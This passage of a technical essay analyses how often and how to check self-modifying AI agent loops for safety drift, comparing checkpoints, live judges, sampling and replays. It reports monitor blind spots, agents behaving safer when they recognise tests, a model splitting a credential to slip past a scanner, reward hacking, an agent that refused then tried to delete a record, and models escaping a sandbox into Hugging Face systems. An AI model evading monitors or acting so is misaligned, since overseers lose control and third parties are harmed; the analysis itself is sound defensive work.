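A cumulative sum also helps the small tests, because a checkpoint with 15 unsafe runs out of 50 adds to the evidence even if it raises no alarm by itself. With the threshold set for the same false-alarm rate per round, a standard approximation gives a mean delay of about 13 rounds for a rise to 30%, half the delay with the fixed limit. For a jump to 60%, the delay is still about 2 rounds. With the cumulative sum, the small tests detect the moderate rise nearly as fast as the large test does, and they detect the jump much faster.

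Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, reach a similar conclusion for factory measurements. When the number of observations per hour is fixed, they find it best to take them one at a time and use a cumulative method. Fixed limits work best with samples of more than one observation, but perform worse overall than the cumulative method. They studied the average and spread of a measured quantity, so their results don't establish the best test size for counts of unsafe runs.

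In an agent loop, each checkpoint also has costs that don't depend on the number of cases, such as copying the state and checking that the environment has reset properly. If these come to $2 per checkpoint, 100 small checkpoints add $200 to the $250 cost of the test runs, while 20 large ones with the same total test cost add $40. Single-case checkpoints would rarely make sense unless the whole procedure is automatic.

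### The square-root rule

The comparison so far has held the budget fixed. To decide how large the budget should be, the operator has to put a price on delay. Let $C$ be the cost of one checkpoint, $\lambda$ the chance per round that drift starts, and $h$ the loss for each round of undetected drift. If the test always detects drift, the average cost per round is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \lambda h\frac{N}{2}$$

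The first term is the cost of testing. The second is the chance that drift starts multiplied by the loss over the average wait for the next checkpoint. Lengthening the interval reduces the first and increases the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}$$

In the example, a checkpoint costs $12.50. Suppose drift starts on average once in 400 rounds and each undetected round costs $50. That loss could arise if drift makes an extra 1% of the 20 interactions in a round unsafe and each unsafe interaction costs $250. The best interval is then

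$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 12.50}{(1/400) \times 50}} \approx 14 \text{ rounds}$$

Over 400 rounds, checkpoints at this interval cost about $360, including the one at the start. Drift has a 63% chance of beginning during the loop. Assuming it begins at most once, the expected loss before detection is about $220. Without checkpoints, the agent would spend an average of 147 rounds in a drifted state, at a cost of about $7,400.

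The best interval grows only with the square root of the cost of a test run. If test runs become four times as expensive, the best interval doubles, so the operator pays twice as much for testing. Under this rule, testing in every round is best only if an undetected round costs about $10,000.

The reasoning comes from quality control and machine maintenance. In *The Economic Design of X̄-Charts Used to Maintain Current Control of a Process* (1956), Duncan studied a factory that periodically measures a sample of its products and looks for a fault when the average falls outside set limits. He showed how to choose the sample size, interval and limits together to bring income close to its maximum. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied the simpler problem of a machine whose failure stays hidden until someone inspects it. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes this model,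 in which the total cost is a fixed sum for each inspection plus a loss for each unit of time between failure and discovery. When the machine is equally likely to fail at any time, Kaio and Osaki's approximate solution reduces to the square-root rule above.

An operator who finds drift in an agent can return it to an earlier saved state instead of repairing it, which isn't possible with a machine. Agents also differ from machines in that they can become slightly less safe, whereas a machine either works or has failed. The rule doesn't account for the size of a change.

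### Adjusting the rule for misses and false alarms

If a checkpoint can miss drift, the average delay is longer than $N/2$. Putting the delay formula from above into the cost equation gives

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda h\,(1/\text{power} - 1/2)}}$$

Kaio and Osaki derive the same correction for inspections that may miss a fault. With 80% power, the best interval in the example falls from 14 rounds to between 11 and 12, and with 50% power it falls to 8. So a weaker test needs more frequent checkpoints, as long as its misses are independent.

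False alarms instead lengthen the best interval. *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) adds the expected cost of investigating them to the cost of each inspection. If an investigation costs $200 and a checkpoint has a 1.27% chance of a false alarm, this adds about $2.50 to the $12.50 for the test runs, and the best interval for a test that never misses drift rises to between 15 and 16 rounds. With the common 5% threshold, false alarms add $10 per checkpoint and the best interval is 19 rounds. Rerunning the test set to confirm an alarm costs only $12.50, so it is usually worth doing before each investigation.

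Testing also adds to the delay. If the loop continues while tests run on a saved state for the length of three rounds, detection comes three rounds later, whatever the interval. Kaio and Osaki's model includes this checking time, which would lengthen the best interval in this example by less than 1%. The same goes for the time an operator needs to find the cause after an alarm. Duncan assumed that the factory keeps running during that search, which may be acceptable for slightly worse products but is harder to justify for an agent that might be leaking passwords.

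### When the inputs are guesses

An operator can get $C$ from an invoice but will usually have to guess $\lambda$ and $h$. The table gives the best interval for a $12.50 checkpoint with a perfect test.

| Loss per undetected round | Drift starts once in 1,600 rounds | Once in 400 rounds | Once in 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 89 | 45 | 22 |
| $50 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| $500 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

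The range from 2 to 89 looks discouraging. But a poor guess costs less than the table suggests, since the total cost changes little near the best interval. An interval that is $r$ times the best one multiplies the cost by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Testing every 20 rounds instead of every 14 therefore raises the cost by only about 6%. If the guess for $\lambda h$ is wrong by a factor of 4, the interval is wrong by a factor of 2 and the cost is 25% above the minimum. If the guess is wrong by a factor of 100, the cost is about five times the minimum.

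Studies of inspection have found similarly small penalties. In Kaio and Osaki's numerical example, three simplified schedules each cost less than 0.5% more than the best one, and they recommend using whichever is convenient. In one of Deeb and Hryniewicz's cases, the approximate interval was about 16% too short but reduced the gain from inspection by only 1%. Both approximations used the correct inputs, so these results don't show that the penalty stays small when an operator's estimate of the loss is badly wrong.

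When $\lambda$ is unknown, the operator can choose an interval that does reasonably well across the plausible range of rates. Suppose drift could start anywhere from once in 100 rounds to once in 1,600. With a loss of $50 per round, the best interval could be as short as 7 rounds or as long as 28. An interval of 14 rounds costs at most 25% more than the best interval for any rate in that range, and no other interval has a lower maximum. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* similarly includes a minimax solution, which minimizes the worst possible cost, for systems whose probability of failure is unknown.

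A previous loop provides limited information about $\lambda$. If an earlier loop of 400 rounds showed no drift, the rule of three from the previous section gives an upper limit of 3 in 400, or about once in 133 rounds. At that rate, the best interval is 8 rounds. The operator would need several such loops, with tasks, memory system and users similar to those of the new loop, before the evidence alone justified an interval of 20.

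The chance of drift may also change as the loop runs. In Zhao and colleagues' household experiment, the unsafe rate rose early and then levelled off, which doesn't fit a constant $\lambda$. Kaio and Osaki's approximation allows for this by making inspection frequency proportional to the square root of the current failure rate, so a loop with four times the usual risk at the start would need checkpoints twice as often during that period.

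Estimating $h$ is harder, partly because the operator has to translate a rise on the test set into extra harm in ordinary use. A 10-point rise on hazardous requests might mean one more unsafe interaction a week or several a day, depending on what users ask. The loss may also grow unevenly over time. If an agent publishes a customer's medical record, detecting the drift five rounds later instead of fifty does little to reduce the harm to that customer.

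For such harms, an operator can set a limit on exposure instead of a price. Suppose the organisation will accept at most 500 interactions with a drifted agent, which is 25 rounds in the example. Checkpoints every 20 rounds with 93% power have about a 94% chance of detecting a sudden rise to 30% within that limit. If that is too low, testing every 12 rounds guarantees at least two checkpoints within the 25 rounds and raises the chance to over 99%, provided their misses are independent. The test runs then cost about $425 over the loop instead of $262.50.

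## What checkpoints miss and what live judging misses

A temporary change can begin and end between two checkpoints, and no later checkpoint will then reveal it, however large the test set. The detection delay calculations don't cover this case because they assumed that a change lasts until someone finds it.

### Short spells between checkpoints

Consider a transient that lasts $L$ rounds in a loop with a checkpoint every $N$ rounds, where $L$ is at most $N$. If the transient is equally likely to begin at any point between checkpoints, $L$ of the $N$ possible starting points put a checkpoint inside it. That checkpoint still has to raise the alarm, and the chance that it does is its power. The chance of catching the transient is therefore

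$$P(\text{caught}) = \text{power} \times \frac{L}{N}$$

In the 400-round example, a checkpoint has 93% power to detect a rise in the unsafe rate from 20% to 30%. If the rise lasts three rounds and $N$ is 20, the chance of catching it is 0.93 × 3/20, or 14%. With five such rises at independent times, the chance of catching at least one is about 53%. Users have 300 interactions with the altered agent during the five rises.

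Adding test cases hardly helps, because even a perfect test would catch only 15% of three-round spells. Shortening the interval between checkpoints does help, which changes how the two equal-budget test plans compare. The table gives the chance of catching one three-round spell.

| Unsafe rate during the spell | 250 cases every 20 rounds | 50 cases every 4 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 14% | 11% |
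| 35% | 15% | 28% |
| 40% | 15% | 50% |
| 60% | 15% | 75% |

The larger test was clearly better at detecting a lasting rise to 30%. When the rise was brief, it was only slightly better at 30% and far worse at higher levels.

The cumulative sum is of little use here. It has lower power at a single checkpoint, so it would catch only 11% of the spells at 30%, and the next normal checkpoint usually resets it to zero.

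An operator can also detect a transient change and then wrongly dismiss it. If the operator repeats the test on the live agent ten rounds after an alarm, the change may be over and the alarm will look false. In that case, only the state saved at the checkpoint still contains the change.

### Spells that keep time with the checkpoints

The formula assumes random timing, and scheduled maintenance can break that assumption. Suppose a loop cleans up its memory at the end of every 20th round by merging duplicate lessons and deleting contradictory ones. Bad lessons build up between cleanups, so the unsafe rate is higher after rounds 15 to 19, 35 to 39 and so on. If the operator runs the test set after rounds 20, 40, 60 and so on, every checkpoint comes right after a cleanup. All 21 checkpoints can then look normal even though the agent is less safe a quarter of the time.

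The formula would give a 23% chance of catching each of these five-round spells and a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of the 20, but the true chance in both cases is zero, apart from false alarms. If the tests instead ran just before each tidying, every checkpoint after the start would show the raised rate, and the change would look permanent.

Wang and colleagues suggest checking alignment every $N$ rounds and having agents periodically delete their oldest memories and prune unsafe content. They don't discuss how to time the checks relative to the cleanup, and an operator who put both on the same schedule could create this blind spot.

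Changing the interval slightly fixes the problem, but slowly. With a checkpoint every 21 rounds, each test falls one round later in the 20-round cycle than the one before, so the first test of a raised state comes after round 315. Testing at a random round within each block of 20 makes the formula valid again.

### Evidence that transients occur

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes the clearest published case, a loop called EPO-Safe. In it, a language model plans moves in a small grid game and keeps a written set of rules for itself. In each round the model makes three attempts, reads the results and rewrites the rules, while its weights stay fixed. The game program warns the model of dangerous moves but never explains why they are dangerous.

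One of the games, Boat Race, has a circular track on which moving clockwise is safe. The agent started out clockwise and triggered no warnings. In one version of the experiment, the program reported that an attempt had involved danger but not at which step. In that version, the agent changed its route in round 1 and triggered 45 warnings over three attempts of 20 steps each. It was back on the safe route by round 2, so testing only the first and last rounds would have shown two perfect results.

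The warnings probably ended the spell. Gallego also ran an agent that received no warnings, and its dangerous moves on the same track rose from 0 to 30 to 45 over the three rounds. He interprets this as reward hacking, meaning the agent exploited a flaw in its reward. But the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so this looks more like a failed attempt to find a better route. Either way, a loop with no safety signal of its own may not recover from unsafe behavior.

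Three rounds of a toy game can't show how often transients happen in working agents, and larger studies add little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed versions of OpenAI's o3-mini through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It reports that deception about tools and sabotage of oversight increased in a version that learned to cheat on programming tests and decreased in the baseline. These are trends over the whole run rather than transients.

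Shao and colleagues let a model train itself on coding tasks it had written, and measured its safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Their smoothed curves show a clear decline, but the smoothing would flatten a brief dip. They conclude that every step contributes to the erosion, but they can't establish that by testing only every tenth step. In a separate customer-service simulation, they ran 10 test queries every 10 rounds, so a single query moved the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points.

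Zhao and colleagues describe the decline in their household agents as lasting rather than "transient noise or fluctuation". That fairly describes the plateau, but brief fluctuations could also have occurred during it. With a checkpoint every 20 tasks, a fluctuation lasting three tasks had at most a 15% chance of coinciding with a checkpoint.

The round-to-round swings in Wang and colleagues' training-based system and the temporary fall in Cheng and colleagues' science scores may also have been transients, but neither case is clear. Transients are possible, but nobody has measured how common they are. Most experiments on agent loops would have missed them, so the scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that they are rare.

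### Harm that a later good score cannot undo

If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person in round 147 and behaves normally by round 160, the checkpoint after round 160 will look fine. The operator then has no particular reason to read the logs and may never learn about the email. Even if the operator finds it, returning the agent to an earlier saved state won't remove the list from the recipient's inbox.

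An incident in July 2026 shows how much can happen before anyone notices. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI said its models had escaped an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the agents were active there from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. By then they had run code on 41 of the platform's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

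OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the tests and attributes the intrusion to the models' attempts to solve them, so this wasn't a case of drift as far as the report shows. But even a good test score on 19 July could not have recovered the downloaded code, and a later test can't undo what a drifted agent has already done either.

Shortening the interval between checkpoints reduces the number of rounds in which such harm can occur. But even with a checkpoint after every round, an agent that can do serious damage within one round can do it before the checkpoint runs.

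### Risks that the test set doesn't contain

A fixed test set covers only the risks its author foresaw before the loop began, but an agent that writes or downloads tools can acquire others during the loop. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. They also failed to recognise and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

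Suppose an agent writes itself a file-sharing tool in round 150 that makes every upload public. The 250 test cases were written before the tool existed. If none of them leads the agent to share a file, the unsafe rate will stay the same. The operator can write a new case, but that case will have no natural starting rate because the starting agent didn't have the tool.

The form of the test also affects what it can detect. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds that nearly all reports of safety decline in self-modifying agents concern text and code. The one exception is SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. Its rate of completed unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after it trained itself. Shao and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also found that the agent avoided phishing websites before training and clicked on them afterwards.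 A test set of written requests would have missed this change because it would not have shown the agent a phishing website.

### Agents that recognise a test

Checkpoints also depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests as it does at work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a possible way such behaviour develops, in which repeated training against an imperfect evaluator can turn a shortcut that worked on one task into a general habit of adapting to whatever the evaluator rewards.

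A change in recognition of that size could hide real drift. Suppose an agent behaves safely whenever it recognises a test and otherwise acts unsafely at its true rate. If $a$ is the share of cases it recognises, the checkpoint measures

$$\text{measured rate} = u(1-a)$$

If the true unsafe rate is 20% and recognition is 2% at the first checkpoint, the measured rate is 19.6%. If the true rate rises to 25% and recognition to 20.6% by the second checkpoint, the measured rate is 19.9%. With 250 cases at each checkpoint, that is 49 unsafe runs and then 50, so almost none of the 5-point rise appears in the measurements.

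The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. The danger is greatest in loops that retrain the model's weights. An agent with fixed weights could remember what tests look like, but it can't learn this from the checkpoints if the operator deletes every test copy afterwards.

### A clean live record

Live judging covers every round, so it doesn't skip short spells of drift that fall between checkpoints. The warnings in Gallego's experiment are in effect a live judge, and they flagged the bad round in Boat Race immediately.

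Another of his games shows how a live record can mislead. In Off Switch, a mechanism freezes the agent in about half of all attempts, and the agent can disable it by stepping on a button. The agent without warnings pressed the button whenever the mechanism didn't stop it first. The program recorded 2 dangerous moves in round 0, none in round 1 and 2 in round 2. Round 1 had none only because the mechanism, by chance, froze the agent in all three attempts.

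Ordinary work can have the same effect for much longer. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of software repair. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A live judge reading the repairs would have seen bug fixes and probably flagged nothing.

Even when users make hazardous requests, there may be too few to reveal a change. If 1% of the 8,000 interactions in the 400-round example are hazardous, the whole loop contains 80 of them, fewer than a third of the cases in one checkpoint. An unsafe rate of 20% would mean 16 unsafe outcomes, and a rate of 30% would mean 24.

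The judge's own errors can hide those eight additional cases. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 400 safe interactions over the loop, and that number would typically vary by about 20 by chance. The drift would add about seven flags. A person could find the true cases among the flags by reviewing them all, but could not detect the drift from the total number of flags.

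The live rate can also change while the agent stays the same. If the share of hazardous requests doubles from 1% to 2%, the number of unsafe outcomes will double too. The operator should care about this increase, but it isn't drift, and returning the agent to an earlier state wouldn't help.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A live judge can label an agent's steps one at a time or read the whole interaction. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) examines how the first approach fails. It uses "safety drift" to mean a sequence of harmless-looking steps within one task that together cause harm, rather than a lasting change in the unsafe rate. In its example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent takes steps that are each a normal part of the job: it searches the database, reads customer emails, saves what it finds to a working file and sends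 out an email that contains the raw customer data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet through 40 simulated office and technical tasks several times each, for 357 runs. They then compared several monitors on 72 of those runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. One monitor was a language model that judged each step in isolation. Another was also given the three most recent actions. Their own monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses earlier runs of the same type of task to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps.

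| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge, with three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The extra context made the judge more suspicious of every run, so it caught two more violations and wrongly flagged three more safe runs.

The comparison is less favourable to the new monitor than it looks, because most of the monitor's accuracy may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in violations, as did 80 of the 100 runs that involved data handling, but only 6 of the 157 runs of system administration and debugging tasks did. Flagging every research, communication and data-handling run would catch 97% of the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the safe runs, which is essentially the monitor's result.

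The definition of a violation also biases the results against the judge. Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules check which tools an agent used and which data it had read, but not what it wrote. An agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still count as having leaked them, and a judge that correctly approved the email would be marked wrong. They acknowledge that this may inflate the number of violations. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about how much a judge misses by looking at single steps, although the customer-feedback example is reason enough not to rely on such a judge.

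A judge can also miss unsafe actions that follow a refusal. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent replied that this would be unethical and illegal, then repeatedly opened the database and tried to run code to remove the record. A judge that labelled only the reply would have counted this as a refusal. The study used just four tasks and mostly older models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

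Reading whole interactions solves both problems within a single task. In an agent loop, though, the steps can be spread over several rounds. An agent might save customers' addresses to its memory in round 40, write a tool for publishing reports in round 60, and include the addresses in a public report in round 75. A judge that reads one interaction at a time could approve the first two, and might approve the third because that interaction doesn't show where the addresses came from.

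### Changes that show only later

Live judging shows when the first unsafe act happens, which can be long after the change that caused it. In the *OpenART Arena* tests (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents first read altered information a median of 23% of the way through a task and first acted unsafely at 64%, with a median of 37 actions in between.

The gap can be even longer across rounds. Suppose a bad lesson affects only one kind of request, which users make once in 2,000 interactions. With 20 interactions per round, the first such request comes 100 rounds later on average, and live judging can't detect the problem until then. A checkpoint every 20 rounds would test the changed behaviour after an average of 10 rounds, if the test set includes that kind of request.

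Judging what the agent stores as well as what it does may still miss drift. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues describe truthful memories that are appropriate as personal background but later make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, a judge reviewing new memories would have no reason to reject a note that a user works as a nurse, yet the note could later make the agent more willing to explain how to give a dangerous dose.

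A live judge may be able to block the unsafe act when it finally occurs, but the lesson behind it can remain in memory. According to the survey, blocking an act rarely shows that its cause can't take effect elsewhere. The next request that retrieves the lesson may look quite different from the one the judge blocked.

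## Combining checkpoints with checks in every round

Checkpoints and live judging cover some of each other's gaps, and several inexpensive additions narrow those that remain.

### Saving every state and testing later

The simplest addition is to copy the state after every round and leave the copies untested until there is a reason to look at them. Suppose the checkpoint after round 140 was normal and the one after round 160 raises the alarm. The operator can find where the change began by repeatedly halving the gap:

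1. The state after round 150 has a raised unsafe rate, so the change began in rounds 141 to 150.
2. The state after round 145 is normal, which leaves rounds 146 to 150.
3. The state after round 147 is raised, which leaves rounds 146 and 147.
4. The state after round 146 is normal, so the change came with round 147.

A gap of 20 rounds takes at most five runs of the test set, or $62.50 at the earlier prices, compared with about $5,000 for testing after every round.

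If the operator calls a state raised when 62 or more of its 250 runs end unsafely, a test will misclassify a state with a true rate of 20% or 30% about 3–4% of the time. Roughly 15% of searches will therefore contain an error by chance. A single wrong result always belongs to one of the two states on either side of the supposed onset, so running the test set again on both will usually expose it, for another $25.

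Halving works best for a sudden, lasting change. If the unsafe rate rose and fell several times between rounds 140 and 160, the search finds a real rise, but perhaps not the first one. If the rate climbed slowly, the search finds only the round in which it crossed the threshold.

If a transient ends before the next checkpoint, the search has no abnormal state to start from, because the states at both ends of the gap are normal. The operator then has to test the saved states one by one, which costs $237.50 for the 19 states in a gap. Testing every third state takes six runs, or $75 per gap, and still includes at least one state from any transient that lasts three rounds or more. Doing this for the whole loop would cost $1,500, so it makes most sense for a gap in which something else looked wrong, such as a user's complaint.

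Saved states take little storage when they consist of text, as in ReasoningBank. Storage is a bigger concern when the loop trains weights. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 400 copies would fill 6.4 terabytes. The operator could keep the weights from every checkpoint and delete the copies in between once the next checkpoint is normal, but could then no longer look for transients in those rounds.

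Stored transcripts are useful in the same way, because a judge can reread them with new criteria. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes such a review of a training run that contributed to the model behind the July 2026 intrusion. The review found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during the run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI had tuned its monitor with knowledge of the incident, so the review doesn't show that the monitor would have detected these trends at the time.

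### What a faithful replay needs

To run the fixed test set on a saved state, the operator needs only the state. Replaying round 147 itself, to learn why the agent acted as it did, also requires the surroundings. Chen and colleagues treat user requests, files, messages and web pages as an external environment separate from the agent's state, so copying the state alone won't preserve them. For a replay, the operator should save:

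- the exact model version and its settings, or the weights if the loop trains them
- the memory in its original order, with the search index and the model that measures similarity
- the code of every tool and the versions of the software packages it uses
- the instructions, the workflow and any updates awaiting approval
- the task, the files and accounts as they stood before the round, and the response from every tool
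- the date and time shown to the agent

Even a complete record won't make the agent repeat itself exactly. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 sequences of inputs that had made a language model break its instructions. They replayed each sequence three times against the same model, and the failure recurred in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%). There were no tools or outside systems to reconstruct, so the failure's absence in the other trials came from the model's randomness and perhaps from the stricter scoring used in the replays. One normal replay therefore doesn't show that a saved state is safe. If every sequence had the same 67.2% chance of reproducing its failure on each replay, three replays would all miss it 3.5% of the time.

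The exact model matters even more. When Jain and colleagues replayed the sequences on a different company's model, only 44 of 372 trials (11.8%) reproduced the failure. An update to the same model would probably change the results less, but a saved memory is of limited use for a replay once the provider has withdrawn the model that used it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also notes that replays can differ because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. After pausing internal access to a long-running model, OpenAI tested new safeguards on replays of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low in severity. The paper gives no counts, and some actions may not have recurred in the replays.

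Stored user requests can also serve as test cases. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the final answer again, and labelled the results automatically. An operator could run the same 200 stored requests on the states after rounds 0 and 160, so that changes in what users ask for can't affect the comparison. An agent with tools would also need the files and accounts that go with each request.

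### Judging a random sample

Where judging every interaction is too expensive, an operator can judge a random share of them. If the loop produces $u$ unsafe acts in separate interactions, the judge reads a share $q$ of all interactions, and its sensitivity is $s$, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-qs)^u$$

With a 5% sample, 90% sensitivity and ten unsafe acts, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.955^{10}$, or 37%. In the example, a 5% sample is one interaction per round and costs $4 over the whole loop. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 29%. For a single unsafe act, the chance is 4.5% with a 5% sample, and even checking every interaction would raise it only to 90%, the judge's sensitivity.

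Sampling therefore suits frequent, minor problems. If a drifted agent commits one unsafe act per round, sampling takes 22 rounds on average to catch one, about as long as the interval between checkpoints. That delay may be acceptable for rude replies but not for leaked passwords.

Sampling is particularly weak against harm spread over several interactions. If an agent stores customers' addresses in one round and publishes them in another, the chance that a 5% sample contains both interactions is 0.25%. Whenever a sampled interaction uses a stored lesson or a tool that the agent wrote, the operator can improve on this by having the judge also read the interaction that created it.

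The interactions the judge reads in each round have to be chosen at random and independently of anything the agent can see. A judge that always reads the first one might never see the tasks that come later.

### Screening every interaction

Judging every interaction catches far more than judging a sample, but it also produces many false flags. The alternative is to screen every interaction with an inexpensive judge and pass only the suspect ones to a better judge.

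Suppose 20 of the 8,000 live interactions are unsafe. The ordinary judge, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, flags 18 of them along with about 399 safe ones. A stronger judge then reads these 417 interactions at $0.05 each. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 95% and its errors are independent of the first judge's, it confirms 17 of the 18 unsafe interactions and clears all but 20 of the safe ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, compared with 4% before.

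| Method | Cost of judging | Chance of catching a single unsafe act | Safe interactions wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% sample, ordinary judge | $4 | 4.5% | about 20 |
| Every interaction, ordinary judge | $80 | 90% | about 400 |
| Every interaction, ordinary judge followed by a stronger one | $101 | 85.5% | about 20 |

For an extra $21, people have about 380 fewer false flags to read. In practice the two judges' errors will overlap, because different models often flag the same innocent transcripts, so more than 20 false flags would probably remain.

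Interactions the screen misses don't go to the stronger judge, so the screen should err on the side of flagging too much. To check the screen, the operator can also send the stronger judge one randomly chosen interaction per round, flagged or not, for $20 over the loop. If none of the 400 sampled interactions is unsafe, the unsafe share of live interactions is probably below 0.75%. That still allows for up to 60 unsafe interactions among the 8,000, so the sample is not a reliable way to catch individual acts, but it would expose a screen that had stopped working.

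When the judge runs matters as much as its accuracy. A judge that reads transcripts at the end of each round can keep a problem from spreading to later rounds, but it can't unsend an email. To prevent a harmful action, the judge has to review it before it takes effect and be able to block it. This slows the agent down, so an operator might reserve this check for actions such as sending messages, deleting files and making payments.

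### Moving the checkpoints

Testing at a random round within each block of 20 prevents checkpoints from always falling at the same point in the maintenance schedule. It increases the average wait for the next checkpoint from 10 rounds to just under 12, and the longest gap from 20 rounds to 39. The operator has to draw a new round for each block, because checkpoints at a fixed interval would still line up with maintenance even if the first one were chosen at random.

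An extra checkpoint also makes sense after a large change, such as a new tool or rewritten instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that safety needs checking both when the agent adopts an update and when it later uses the updated state. For a large update, the operator can also run the test set on an updated copy before changing the live agent. If the test is sensitive to the change, this keeps users from dealing with the altered agent.

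In a system like ReasoningBank, nearly every task adds lessons, so a change in the memory is not a useful trigger for an early checkpoint. A better trigger is a change in the lessons the agent would read. After every round, a program can run just the similarity search for each of the 250 test cases, without running the agent, and compare the retrieved lessons with those from the last checkpoint. The operator might bring the next checkpoint forward if a quarter of the cases would now receive different lessons. That threshold is a guess, and the first few checkpoints will show whether it is too low.

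The interval can also depend on the last result. Reynolds, Amin, Arnold and Nachlas proposed this for factory control charts in 1988, under the name *variable sampling intervals*. The wait before the next sample is long if the last result was close to normal and short if it was high but below the alarm limit.

In the example, the operator could wait 23 rounds after a checkpoint with up to 55 unsafe runs, and 5 rounds after one with 56 to 64. An unchanged agent produces 56 to 64 unsafe runs about 18% of the time, so the average interval is still about 20 rounds and the amount of testing stays about the same. If the unsafe rate rises to 25%, the mean detection delay falls from 43 rounds to about 26. If it rises to 30%, the delay is about 12 rounds with either schedule, because the first checkpoint after the change usually detects it. The method therefore helps with moderate changes that a single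 checkpoint often misses.

### A few cases in every round

Another option is to run a small test after every round and the full set every 20 rounds. For the small test, the operator can pick ten serious cases that the agent handles safely almost every time, rather than a random sample. One such case might be a request to email a password to a stranger. One unsafe outcome could be chance, but several in the same round would be very unusual.

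The operator first needs to know how rare these failures are. Running the ten cases 30 times each on the starting state costs $15, and if all 300 runs end safely, the average failure rate is probably below 1%. At that rate, if the alarm goes off at three or more failures out of ten, the chance of a false alarm in 400 rounds is less than 5% for an unchanged agent.

If a change makes the agent fail half the time on these cases, the small test has a 95% chance of detecting it in the first round. If the failure rate rises to only 20%, the chance is 32% per round, or 69% over a change that lasts three rounds. A checkpoint every 20 rounds has at most a 15% chance of detecting the same three-round change.

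The daily cases cost $0.50 a round, or $200 for the loop. They measure gradual drift poorly, because a moderate loss of caution appears first in cases that the agent already handles inconsistently, so the full test set still has to cover those cases.

### What developers monitored in 2026

The monitoring AI companies described in 2026 mostly covered models in training, evaluations and use by their own staff, rather than agents that store lessons. Their pages are still a guide to how much live judging is feasible at scale.

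In July, OpenAI described a monitor for long-running models that reads the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company built it after one such model split a credential into two fragments to get it past a scanner that looked for complete credentials.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra class, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The monitors read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. According to the technical report, the wider goal is to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

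Before the incident, the monitors covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations from which the models escaped. IT Brief Australia had earlier reported, citing an OpenAI post, that less than 0.1% of internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. That figure did not measure coverage of other kinds of work. An operator should list every place where the agent runs, including tests and scheduled jobs, before calculating a percentage.

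Anthropic combined sampling with a second stage. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's own report, the share of internal traffic that its monitors read depended on the type:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
| --- | --- |
| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent programs | all |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
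| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

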